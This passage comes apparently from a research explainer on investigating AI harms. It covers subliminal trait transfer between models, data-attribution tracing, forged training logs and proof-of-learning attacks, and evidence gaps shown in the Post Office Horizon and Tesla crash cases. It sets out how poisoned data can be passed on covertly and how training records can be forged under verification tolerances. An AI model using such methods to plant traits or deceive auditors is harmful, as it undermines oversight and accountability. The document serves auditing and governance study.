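In the cases discussed so far, an investigator who found the right examples could at least recognise them, because openly violent conversations or insecure code could plausibly cause violent or insecure outputs. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026, a model picks up a trait from unrelated data, so an investigator could read the examples responsible without recognising them.

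In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. CodeTracer would not help here, because lists of numbers don't resemble a preference for cats.

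Gradient scores might still work, since they don't depend on what the data means. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models, using preferences for three animals in each. The best method, EK-FAC, adjusts the inner product for how changes to different weights affect one another. For one model whose teacher preferred dogs, training on the 30% of number sequences with the highest scores was enough to pass on the whole preference. Training on the lowest-scoring sequences left the student with a weaker preference for dogs than before training.

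But the method worked less well with elephants on the same model. In three of the nine combinations, training on the highest-scoring sequences produced no detectably stronger preference than training on the lowest-scoring ones. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain the differences. An investigator with an unfamiliar model would therefore first have to test whether the method works on it.

Scoring individual numbers usually worked better than scoring whole sequences. It worked even better to look for the few numbers that would have been different if the teacher model had preferred another animal. This method requires several versions of the teacher with different preferences, which an investigator is unlikely to have if she does not know what the attacker wanted.

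It is unclear how often subliminal learning happens outside such experiments. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a popular method that needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on instead, and only for some sizes of add-on. It also depended on using the same system prompt during and after the student's training. In one case, a student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the original prompt and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training.

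If Nief and colleagues are right, an attacker could not rely on this channel without knowing how the developer would train and deploy the model. But their experiments used fairly small public models, and Cloud and colleagues also observed the effect in larger OpenAI models, whose fine-tuning method OpenAI does not disclose.

Tracing also requires someone to have noticed the behaviour. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested an auditor who could compare the finished student model with several untainted ones but did not know what trait to look for. The auditor almost always detected a preference for a single word, but missed a broader behaviour. Such a miss would leave an investigator with no harmful output to trace.

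Subliminal learning also gives an insider an unusually good excuse. Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, so a developer could pass on a trait without knowing it existed. The number lists would look the same if someone had used them to pass on the trait on purpose. The best evidence would be the teacher model's instructions, if anyone had saved them.

### False reports and borrowed names

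All these tools depend on reports of genuine failures, but attackers can submit false ones. Someone who wanted to frame a colleague could report an invented bad suggestion that resembled code the colleague wrote years earlier. CodeTracer might then find the colleague's file. Gao and colleagues admit that their tool is vulnerable to this and suggest that a person review reports first. One obvious check is to enter the reported prompt into a saved copy of the model and see whether it gives the same answer.

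A genuine failure may have a cause other than poisoned data. If someone raised the lender's threshold, the scores would still rank some loans as more influential, even though those loans did not cause the failure. The lender should therefore rule out the threshold and the data feed as causes before it starts tracing. It also needs to know that the dataset it is searching produced the model, since a developer can present a false training record.

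A contributor's name on poisoned data also does not show who poisoned it. Jia and colleagues count genuine participants as malicious if an attacker has taken over their systems. Shan and colleagues describe an intruder who breaks into the server after the company has screened its data but before training begins. The poisoned loans would then be in a folder labelled with the vendor's name, although the vendor never sent them. The lender could discover this by comparing the folder with the vendor's own copy, if the vendor kept one.

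The lender might overcome all these obstacles and find that the 400 loans with changed labels have the highest scores. Retraining on the correct labels could then confirm that the changes caused the harm, and an upload log might show whose account made them. But the scores can't show whether a clerk changed the labels deliberately, because a loan wrongly marked "defaulted" has the same gradient, and so the same score, whether she marked it out of malice or by mistake.

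## Can a developer misstate what a model was trained on?

Tracing a wrongful rejection to 400 mislabelled loans works only if the lender searches the data its model was trained on. Suppose an outside developer trained the model and has the only records of the training data. If the developer poisoned the model, it could give a regulator who asks for that data 50,000 correctly labelled loans instead, and no tracing tool would find anything wrong with them.

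Developers have other reasons to lie about training data. They may have used copyrighted work without permission, or kept using someone's personal data after that person withdrew consent. The only rigorous way to make a model unlearn data is usually to retrain it without that data. That is expensive, so a developer may be tempted to claim that it never used the data. Much of the research on false training records is about this kind of denial, but the same methods of falsifying records would help someone hide poisoned data.

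The regulator could retrain the model from scratch on the 50,000 loans and compare the results. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) gives two reasons why this is impractical. A government that did it routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined, and no two training runs end with exactly the same weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check training in small pieces.

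### A record that someone else can replay

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the best-known method. (They are not the group behind FLForensics.) A *proof of learning* is a log of the training run. It contains checkpoints of the model, the batch of data used at each step, and settings such as the learning rate. Each step follows the same rule:

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η∇L(Bᵢ; θᵢ)

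Here θᵢ is the list of weights before the step, Bᵢ the batch, L the model's average error on that batch, ∇L the gradient of that error and η the learning rate. A verifier loads θᵢ, applies the rule to Bᵢ and gets its own version of the next checkpoint, θ′ᵢ₊₁. It accepts the step if

‖θ′ᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ₊₁‖ ≤ ε

The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of weights, which the verifier computes by squaring the difference for each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The tolerance ε is the largest distance the verifier will attribute to harmless numerical noise.

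Jia and colleagues designed the log to settle disputes over stolen models. They argued that a thief with only the finished weights would need at least as much computing to work backwards to a valid log as to train the model.

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) points out that a dishonest developer can fake a training log much more easily than someone who stole the model. A thief who has only the finished model would have to repeat the training to get a log. The developer already has the real log and can alter the few entries that show the data it wants to hide.

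A developer can misstate the training data because a batch affects a training step only through its average gradient. Suppose a lender's model has two weights, and one batch contains two loans with gradients (2, −1) and (0, 3). Their average is (1, 1), so with a learning rate of 0.01, both weights fall by 0.01. Two other loans with gradients (1, 2) and (1, 0) have the same average. If the first batch included a mislabelled loan, the developer could list the second batch in its place, and rerunning the step would produce the same weights. This is *data forging*, which means presenting a false training record in which other data appear to have produced the same model. It is much harder with millions of weights, because the two averages must match for every weight.

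### Why honest records do not replay exactly

Data forging would be even harder if the verifier could demand a perfect match. It often can't, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, because it would round away each 0.4 in turn. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round it to 101.

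Real computers keep more digits, but a training step adds up a great many numbers. The order of addition can also change between runs, because machine learning software uses *auto-tuning*, which times several ways of doing a calculation and chooses the fastest for the hardware. *Reproduction error* is the small numerical difference that appears when someone recomputes an honestly reported step.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured it. They trained four models, recomputed the steps ten times and recorded the largest distance from the original checkpoints. The smallest model had 1,601 weights and learned from census-style tables. The others were LeNet, which reads handwritten digits and has 61,706 weights, a language model for film reviews with 657,758, and an image classifier with about 5.7 million. At standard precision,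 no error exceeded about 10⁻⁶, or one millionth, and larger models did not have consistently larger errors. For LeNet, the conditions of the replay mattered a good deal:

| How Suliman and colleagues replayed LeNet's training | Largest reproduction error (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Same type of graphics card, auto-tuning off | 0 |
| Same type of graphics card, auto-tuning on | 10⁻⁸ |
| Different type of card, auto-tuning on | 10⁻⁷ |
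| Different type of card, auto-tuning off | 10⁻⁶ |
| Training and replay in bfloat16, a faster format that keeps fewer digits | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

These figures make it hard for the verifier to choose a tolerance. Suppose it tests its own graphics card, finds errors of about 10⁻⁸ and sets the tolerance there. An honest developer who used a different card could produce errors of 10⁻⁶ and fail. If the verifier raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ to avoid this, it also accepts any forged step with an error below that. A developer who forged a step can then blame the mismatch on the hardware, which does normally produce mismatches of that size.

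### Can a developer swap the data unnoticed?

*zkUnlearner* (2025) distinguishes *exact forgery*, in which the false batch produces the same update as the real one, from *approximate forgery*, in which the update differs slightly. Researchers have disagreed about data forging partly because some meant exact forgery and others meant approximate forgery.

Thudi and colleagues started the argument by proving that two datasets with no records in common can produce nearly the same model. Their proof relies on averaging. If a batch contains b examples drawn at random from the same source, the chance that its update differs from the typical update by more than ε is at most

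σ² / (bε²)

where σ measures how much the updates from single examples vary. As b grows, all batches produce nearly the same update, so one can stand in for another.

The theorem assumes the developer can make batches as large as it likes and collect unlimited new data. If σ is 0.01 and the verifier's tolerance is one millionth, the formula doesn't guarantee a match unless a batch contains more than 100 million examples. Smaller batches might still match, but the developer would have to find them.

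Thudi and colleagues therefore also searched for substitute batches. For steps in LeNet's training that used a particular image, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the real one. The resulting checkpoints differed from the real ones by less than 10⁻⁴, and by about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000. They concluded that no training log can prove that a developer left a record out of training, and that a developer's only auditable claim is that it ran a particular procedure under outside scrutiny.

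*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes how a developer could deny having trained a model on a particular record. The accuser uses *membership inference*, a statistical test for guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The developer answers with a "proof of repudiation", a forged training log that appears to produce almost the same model without the record.

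They tested this on LeNet and two image classifiers with 1.5 and 5.75 million weights. A repudiation counted as valid if the forged model's weights were close to the original's and standard membership tests gave the same answers for both. The forged steps did not have to match as closely as honest ones do. They could produce a valid repudiation for at least 98.8% of the handwritten digits and 87.8% of the colour photographs.

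Kong and colleagues write that such a log would be enough to raise a reasonable doubt in court. Reasonable doubt is the criminal standard, but disputes about copyright or personal data are often civil. A log showing that the developer could have trained the model without the disputed record is weak evidence that it did so, especially if an invoice shows that it bought the record. The method also fails for unusual records, because nothing else in the dataset has a similar gradient. An accuser who knows how many records the dataset contained would also notice that one was missing.

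Teodora Baluta and colleagues took the opposite view in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023). They gave conditions that a verifier can check at a saved checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of samples could have produced the same training step. The conditions held at every checkpoint they sampled, including some that earlier methods had classed as forgeable. The researchers also found that small errors grew during training until the final models were noticeably different. In a talk on this work, Baluta proposed that courts use the test to settle, beyond reasonable doubt, whether a company had trained on an artist's work.

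This proof is about exact forgery, so a verifier can use it to catch a forger only if they can require zero error. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta's group argues that verifiers can require this, because every step should replay exactly with the original random seeds, software and hardware, and any difference suggests tampering. Suliman's own measurements support this, since LeNet's error was zero on the same type of card with auto-tuning off. But the original hardware may no longer be available, in which case an honest developer would also fail the zero-error test.

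Suliman and colleagues tested whether published forgery methods are accurate enough for their errors to be mistaken for the noise that arises when a training step is reproduced. They used those methods to forge steps from their own training logs and compared the errors with the largest reproduction errors they had measured.

| What the forger replaced | Number format | Size of the forging error |
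|---|---|---|
| The whole batch | Standard or float16 | At least 10,000 times the reproduction error |
| The whole batch | bfloat16 | About 100 times |
| One example in 2,000 | Standard | From about 10 to nearly 100,000 times |
| One example in 100 | bfloat16 | Sometimes about the same, sometimes 10 times or more |

A verifier who has measured reproduction error properly would therefore catch most of these forgeries. The exception is the last row, where a forger who replaces one record can sometimes keep the error small enough to pass as reproduction error. But training usually uses each record once in every pass through the data, so the forger has to succeed each time, and the errors varied widely from one stage of training to another.

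The forging errors were largest when the model did badly on the example being replaced, since such an example has a large gradient and few other examples can produce a similar one. This may make poisoned data harder to deny than ordinary data, because a model at first does badly on mislabeled examples, such as a good borrower marked as a defaulter. However, none of these studies tested whether a forged record could hide poisoned examples, and a model that has fully learned the poison may no longer get them wrong.

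Thudi's best result, an error of about 10⁻⁶, is less alarming than it once looked because it is roughly 100 times the error Suliman and colleagues measured for LeNet on a single type of card. But it is no larger than the error they found between honest runs on two types of card with auto-tuning off, so whether it passes depends on the verifier knowing which hardware the developer used.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to the largest models. The largest model that Suliman and colleagues tested was less than a two-thousandth of the size of the 13-billion-weight models that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Developers commonly train large language models at lower precision (bfloat16) and with very large batches, both of which make forgery easier, according to Suliman and colleagues.

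### Could a better forger do it?

The published methods look for replacements among the developer's remaining records. A forger could also invent records. Suliman and colleagues showed that this cannot work exactly for a simple, fully connected network trained on one example at a time, because two different examples never have the same gradient. With larger batches, it sometimes can. If each example has d numbers, the batch has b examples and the network's first layer has d₁ units, there are infinitely many false batches with exactly the right gradient whenever

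db > d₁(d + b)

For images of 784 pixels in batches of 100, the condition holds only if the first layer has 88 units or fewer. Many networks are much wider, although the formula does not rule out forging them in some other way.

Invented examples may also look wrong. Suliman and colleagues made a false batch of digit images with an error of about 10⁻⁷, far lower than in the published attacks, but their method did not guarantee pixel values that a real image file can contain. They suspect, but have not proved, that finding a false batch of valid images is computationally infeasible. A loan record might be easier to invent, since an income of 31,207 looks as plausible as one of 31,200. The regulator would do best to check whether the borrower exists.

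Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacements are. They consider all the data points whose gradient is within ε of the target's, and ask what volume these points occupy in the space of possible data. Under fairly mild mathematical assumptions, the volume shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2)

Again, d is the number of values in each example. The number of directions in which someone could change the example with little effect on the gradient is roughly r, which is 2 for linear regression. If each example is a loan with 20 values, the exponent is (20 − 2)/2 = 9, so making the tolerance ten times tighter shrinks the bound by a factor of a billion.

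A developer who picked records at random would therefore almost never find a match, but a forger can instead construct a false batch by solving equations, as Suliman and colleagues did. Dixit and colleagues reply that such data would be so unusual that statistical tests could expose it. That is plausible, but their argument shows only that matching points are rare, not that all of them look unusual.

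They also qualify Baluta's finding that small errors grow. If the model's error surface is shaped like a simple bowl, replacing a well-chosen record leaves the final model almost unchanged, because later training steps bring the two versions back together. Deep networks have much more complicated error surfaces, so a verifier who replays a long stretch of training, instead of restarting from each checkpoint, may see the discrepancy caused by a forgery grow. Honest rounding errors grow too, so the verifier would have to allow a wider tolerance.

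### Inventing the checkpoints as well

Data forging leaves the real checkpoints in place. A developer could also make up the intermediate checkpoints and pretend that the model reached its final weights in a different way. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first successful attack of this kind, within months of Jia's proposal. The forged logs passed verification and took far fewer computing resources to produce than training the model.

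The attack exploits the verifier's tolerance, ε. If two invented checkpoints are less than ε apart, a training step that barely changes the weights will seem to lead from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues produced such steps by adjusting the data until training on it had almost no effect on the weights. According to Suliman and colleagues, the attack fails when the verifier requires checkpoints at short intervals, and nobody has shown that the adjusted images would be valid.

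Fang and colleagues, in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), got a similar result with a tiny learning rate, which makes every training step small regardless of the data. A verifier might find this suspicious, and both attacks require the developer to know the tolerance in advance. Keeping the tolerance secret would help, but a developer who fails the test will reasonably want to know what it was.

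*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists designing a proof of learning that withstands such attacks as an unsolved problem, and cites Fang's view that solving it depends on a better understanding of how training works. Honest logs are still useful despite the attacks. A log that fails still needs explaining, but one that passes is weaker evidence than Jia and colleagues originally claimed.

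### How many steps to check

Even a perfect test catches a false step only if the verifier replays it. Suppose the developer went through the 50,000 loans 20 times in batches of 100. Each pass takes 500 steps, so the whole run takes 10,000.

If 5 of those steps are false and the regulator checks 100 at random, each false step has a 1% chance of being checked. The chance of missing all five is about 0.99⁵, or 95%, so the regulator finds at least one about 5% of the time. For a 95% chance, it would need to check about 4,500 steps, nearly half the training run.

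How many steps a lie affects depends on how the developer used the data:

| What the developer is hiding | False steps out of 10,000 | Chance that 100 random checks include one |
|---|---|---|
| 400 bad loans packed into five batches and used once | 5 | 5% |
| One bad loan, used in every pass | 20 | 18% |
| 400 bad loans, shuffled normally and used in every pass | About 5,500 | Almost 100% |

Spot checks are therefore good at exposing an ordinary poisoned dataset with false labels in the log, but they can easily miss a developer who arranged the training order so that only a small part of the log is false. When the bad loans are packed together, the model sees them only once, and later training on clean data may weaken what it learned from them. The developer could reduce that risk by putting them near the end of training.

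Jia and colleagues' method also lets the verifier choose which steps to replay, such as those that changed the model most, instead of picking them at random. A developer who knows how the steps are chosen can try to keep the false ones small. If the false steps fall within the tolerance, the regulator could replay all 10,000 and still accept every one.

The log is also large. If a model had a billion weights of two bytes each, saving a checkpoint at each of 10,000 training steps would take 20,000 gigabytes. Developers usually save checkpoints less often, and the verifier then has to rerun the training steps between them.

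### Making the lie harder to tell

Choi and colleagues combined several checks, which together cost as little as 1.3% of the computing power used for the original training. The developer gives the verifier a *training transcript* containing the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier must be someone the developer trusts with its secrets. (Researchers are also trying to remove that requirement with zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing the data behind it.)

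One check, taken from Fang's group, makes the replay test harder to cheat with tiny steps. The verifier divides the distance between the recomputed and reported checkpoints by the average of how far the weights moved in the log and in the replay. Suppose the weights moved by 0.001 according to the log but do not move at all on replay. The raw distance is only 0.001, which might pass. The average movement is 0.0005, so the relative error is 2, the highest possible score.

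The second check works because a model in training does unusually well on examples it has just trained on, and the effect then fades. The verifier compares the model's error on examples from a segment of the log with its average error on data it never trained on. If the developer used those examples in that segment, the model's error on them should drop sharply relative to that average at the next checkpoint. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in the Pythia language models, and it was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. The check needs only a small sample of the data, so a verifier can run it on every segment.

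It also puts an upper limit on how much of the listed data the developer skipped. By definition, 10% of unused examples have jumps in the bottom tenth for unused data. Suppose only 4% of the examples listed for a segment fall that low. Even if all of those were unused, the developer can have skipped at most about 4/10, or 40%, of the segment. The limit should be much lower if the log is accurate.

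The third check has to begin before training. The developer commits to the random seed that determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data, in a way the verifier can confirm later. This stops the developer from choosing a convenient starting point or rearranging the batches afterwards. According to Choi and colleagues, it also rules out Kong's repudiations, since a forger must be able to choose which records go into which batch. It would also prevent the developer from packing 400 bad loans into five batches. If the seed came from someone other than the developer, the check should also block the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues planted through the random numbers used in training.

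Choi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that their checks are secure. They also accept a large gap, because any check that takes much less computation than retraining is almost certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. They concentrated on catching developers who misstate a substantial part of their data. Their checks would expose a company that trained on a million stolen books, but might miss poisoning as small as that in Souly's experiments.

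If the developer's log fails, the regulator still has to rule out an honest mistake. The developer may have recorded the wrong graphics card or handed over last month's version of the dataset, and can support that explanation by replaying the log successfully with the right card or dataset. A forgery is harder to explain as a mistake if the real log turns up, because the published forging methods start from the real log and change selected batches. A backup that matches the forgery everywhere except in the steps with the 400 bad loans would be strong evidence that someone chose what to hide.

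A training log can pass every check even if someone tampered with the data before the developer received it. If a clerk at the lender changed the labels before sending the loan records, the developer could log its training honestly and every step would replay correctly, because the model did learn from those labels.

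## Whom do missing records protect?

If the clerk changed the labels before the loan records left the lender, only records the lender kept can show that she did it. An older copy of the file would show which labels changed, and an access log might show whose account changed them. Many organisations have neither, usually for innocent reasons.

### How records go missing

Some records are missing because they were never made. Suppose the lender keeps its labels in a database table that stores only the current value of each entry, as many databases do by default. When the clerk changes "repaid" to "defaulted", the database overwrites the old label, so it is lost even though nobody deleted a record.

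Other records exist but don't show which person acted. The lender's six analysts might share one login because the software company charges per user, so the log would list only the shared account.

Records also expire. If the lender keeps access logs for 30 days to save space, the log from February will be gone by the time applicants complain in May. Old datasets may disappear even sooner, because a monthly script overwrites the last training file with the new one.

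A surviving log may not be trustworthy. Administrators can often edit the logs of the systems they run, including entries about themselves. A tamper-evident log lets others detect later edits and deletions, but not every organisation uses one. Sometimes the only copy belongs to the party under suspicion, as it did when xAI and ByteDance investigated themselves. Outsiders then have to rely on that party's account of whether the log exists and what it contains.

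### What a log entry is worth

Suppose 12 people could have changed the labels and exactly one of them did. Without records or any other evidence, each has a 1 in 12 chance of being the culprit, or about 8%.

Now suppose the lender finds a log entry showing that account A, which belongs to one of the 12, made the change. If A did it, there is a 95% chance that the log would show this. If someone else did it, there is a 1% chance that the log would wrongly point to A. The probability that A is the culprit is then

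(0.95 × 1/12) / (0.95 × 1/12 + 0.01 × 11/12) = 0.95 / 1.06 ≈ 90%

In 1,200 such cases, A would be guilty in 100, and the log would point to A in 95 of those. Someone else would be guilty in the other 1,100, and the log would point to A in 11 of those. So A would be guilty in 95 of the 106 cases where the log points to A.

The result depends heavily on how easily others could produce that entry. If A's colleagues know her password, the chance of a false entry might be 5% instead of 1%. The log would then wrongly point to A in 55 cases, and the probability that she did it would fall to 95 / 150, or about 63%. That might satisfy a civil court, but it would leave about a 37% chance that A is innocent.

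All of this assumes that someone tampered with the labels. If there is an even chance that a faulty script changed them instead, and the log would also point to A in 5% of those cases, the probability that she is guilty falls to about 45%.

Losing a good log therefore helps the culprit and harms the other suspects. With the more reliable log, A was 90% likely to be guilty and each of her 11 colleagues was less than 1% likely. Without it, each of the 12 is again 8% likely to be guilty. If the lender decides to dismiss anyone it cannot clear, 11 innocent people could lose their jobs.

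### When a court assumes that the computer is right

Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people using computer records that were wrong. From 1999, *sub-postmasters*, the self-employed people who run local branches, kept their accounts on Horizon, a system built by Fujitsu. Because of faults, Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the supposedly missing money and prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) puts the number of incorrect prosecutions at over 900. Many of those convicted went to prison, and many were ruined financially.

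One obvious defence for sub-postmasters was that someone else had altered their branch's accounts. For years, the Post Office denied that anyone could do this remotely. In December 2019, a High Court judge found that Fujitsu staff had been able to insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that some of these would have looked like the sub-postmaster's own work. Software faults probably caused far more of the shortfalls than remote changes did, but the denial still hurt the defendants because it took away an innocent explanation that they had no means of proving themselves.

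The law made that claim hard to challenge. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* explains that until Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act in 2000, anyone who wanted to use computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly.

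A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption by showing that the system was faulty. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error reports and detailed audit data, so sub-postmasters needed records that only their accusers could get. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office also spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

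An English court trying an analyst for changing loan labels would likewise start by assuming that the log pointing to her account was accurate. To challenge it, she would need evidence of a fault in a system that her employer controls.

The government has been reviewing the rule slowly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views in January 2025. One option is to make prosecutors prove that software was working before they can rely on its output. Computer Weekly reported that BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption increasingly unfit, and that the former lawyer Stephen Mason wanted experts to write and regularly update a code of practice for judges and lawyers. By September 2026, well over a year after the consultation closed, the government did not appear to have published a response.

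The Ministry worries that proving every device reliable would slow down trials. That concern is fair if the rule would cover every text message, so one question in the review is whether courts should treat some kinds of digital evidence differently from others. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system works can still hide reports of its faults, and the Ministry cautions that no change to the presumption would have stopped the Post Office from deliberately withholding evidence.

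Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024, but the law did not cover cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions. The department prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud and was still reviewing those cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

### Neglect or destruction?

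Investigators usually cannot tell from a record's absence whether someone destroyed it, because a script that clears out old logs and an employee who deletes one log leave the same gap. An employee who deleted a log can therefore blame the script.

A missing record is less suspicious if the organisation often loses records anyway. Suppose that a log is missing at the lender, and that three of the 12 suspects are administrators who could have deleted it. Any of the three would certainly have done so if guilty. The other nine suspects had no way to delete it.

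| Chance that the lender would lose the log by accident | Probability that a given administrator did it | Probability that a given other suspect did it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 21% | 4% |
| 80% | 10% | 8% |

The missing log is strong evidence against the administrators at a careful lender, which seldom loses records, but almost worthless as evidence at a careless one. A guilty administrator at the careless lender therefore benefits from years of other people's neglect. At the careful lender, an innocent administrator and her two colleagues come under suspicion even if the log disappeared by accident.

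Timing and selectivity can help to separate the two explanations. A missing log is more suspicious if the logs from the nights before and after survive, as is deleting files just after learning of an investigation. In *WeRide Corp. et al v. Huang et al* (2020), a dispute between two self-driving car companies, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted sanctions over the destruction of evidence. The defendants' staff had started using an app with disappearing messages after the court stepped in to preserve evidence, which was hard to explain as ordinary housekeeping.

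Neglect can also lead to concealment. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a cover-up at the courts service of England and Wales after a bug lost evidence, overwrote it, or made it appear lost. Covering up an accidental loss like this one leaves much the same traces as covering up a crime.

### The Tesla data that turned up in a coffee shop

A fatal crash in Florida shows that the question can be hard to settle even after the missing data reappear. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo and, by his account, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He looked down for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The dispute was over a record of what Autopilot had detected, though nobody claimed that anyone had tampered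 with the system itself.

Within about three minutes, the car had packed its video and sensor data into a "snapshot", uploaded it to Tesla and deleted its own copy, according to Electrek (2025). This deletion was standard practice. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued, and they began asking Tesla for the data in May 2023, but Tesla replied that it had no snapshot.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it normally finds a snapshot by searching for the identification number of the car's Autopilot computer or of the trip. It said neither search had found anything, so it had concluded that the car never sent the file.

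In August 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker working for the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, objected because starting it could trigger updates that overwrote the snapshot. He worked from a forensic copy instead and found the snapshot within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received it after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had had the data all along.

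The plaintiffs believed this was deliberate. A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. A Tesla technician who helped the police in 2019 swore that he had never powered up the Autopilot computer, but Tesla later withdrew that testimony because other evidence contradicted it. Bolado (2025) reported in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* that a Tesla software engineer, in a deposition played at the trial, could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved.

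Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said it would never have hidden the data, because they showed McGee had time to react. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since the plaintiffs used the same data to argue that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away and still planned a path through the spot where the couple stood. Tesla could not have known in advance which interpretation a jury would prefer.

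Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she made Tesla pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it. Electrek's account of a years-long deception therefore goes further than the court did. Bloom's finding also does not establish that the failure was innocent, only that the plaintiffs had not proved intent.

In a separate Florida lawsuit, a state judge did find that Tesla had acted wilfully or with "deliberate disregard" of court orders. According to CleanTechnica (2025), Tesla handed over about 5,200 pages in March 2025 without the reports that the court had ordered it to produce in 2023, and then 123,000 pages in July, four days before a hearing. The judge could assess this sequence of events because the orders were written and the deliveries were dated. In the Benavides case, the parties never agreed on a written version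 of an important spoken order, so Tesla could argue that it had not disobeyed an order.

In August 2025, the jury in the Benavides case found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Before the data turned up, McGee had been the obvious person to blame, much like the operators Elish wrote about. But the missing data may also have hurt Tesla. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had inflamed the jury with a false story of a cover-up, and quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who said she thought the cover-up explained the punitive damages. Jurors do not give reasons, so her view is only a guess. But if she is right, and Tesla's explanation for the missing data is true, a faulty search cost the company up to $200 million.

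Bloom upheld the verdict, Stempel reported in February (*Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). The case then went to a federal appeals court, where the plaintiffs argued in September that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects in the car (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

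### The case against recording everything

The lender could respond by recording everything anyone does and keeping it forever. Some of these records would be cheap to store. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a day and saves 100 kilobytes for each, a year of inputs and decisions takes up about 37 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A log of who changed the labels or the threshold would be even smaller. Saving every checkpoint of a large model would cost much more.

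Reading the records takes more work than storing them. The average fraud case in England and Wales contains over 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Police officers spent roughly 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure work and case files that prosecutors then decided needed no further action. The Home Office wants AI to sort and summarise this material, which could save a great deal of time. But if a summary omits the one relevant log entry, that entry would in effect be missing for anyone who reads only the summary, even though it was stored.

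Privacy is a stronger objection. The lender's old training files contain the incomes and debts of real people, including applicants it turned down, and every extra copy is one more that could be stolen. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. The lender could keep only a checksum of each old file, which reveals nothing about these people, but investigators could not then tell which 400 labels were different.

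Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Training logs reveal how a developer built its model, and a lender's thresholds could help applicants game its system. Tighter security keeps these records from rivals and thieves, but it can also leave only the company able to read them. The hacker in the Benavides case told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been restricting access to crash data, and that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

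If six analysts share an account, the lender only needs to give each of them a login to see who does what. To learn what they intended, it might want to read their messages and record their screens, which would intrude on five innocent people to catch one. Staff who know that the lender may read their messages might also discuss sensitive decisions in person, which would deprive it of the emails that investigators find most useful.

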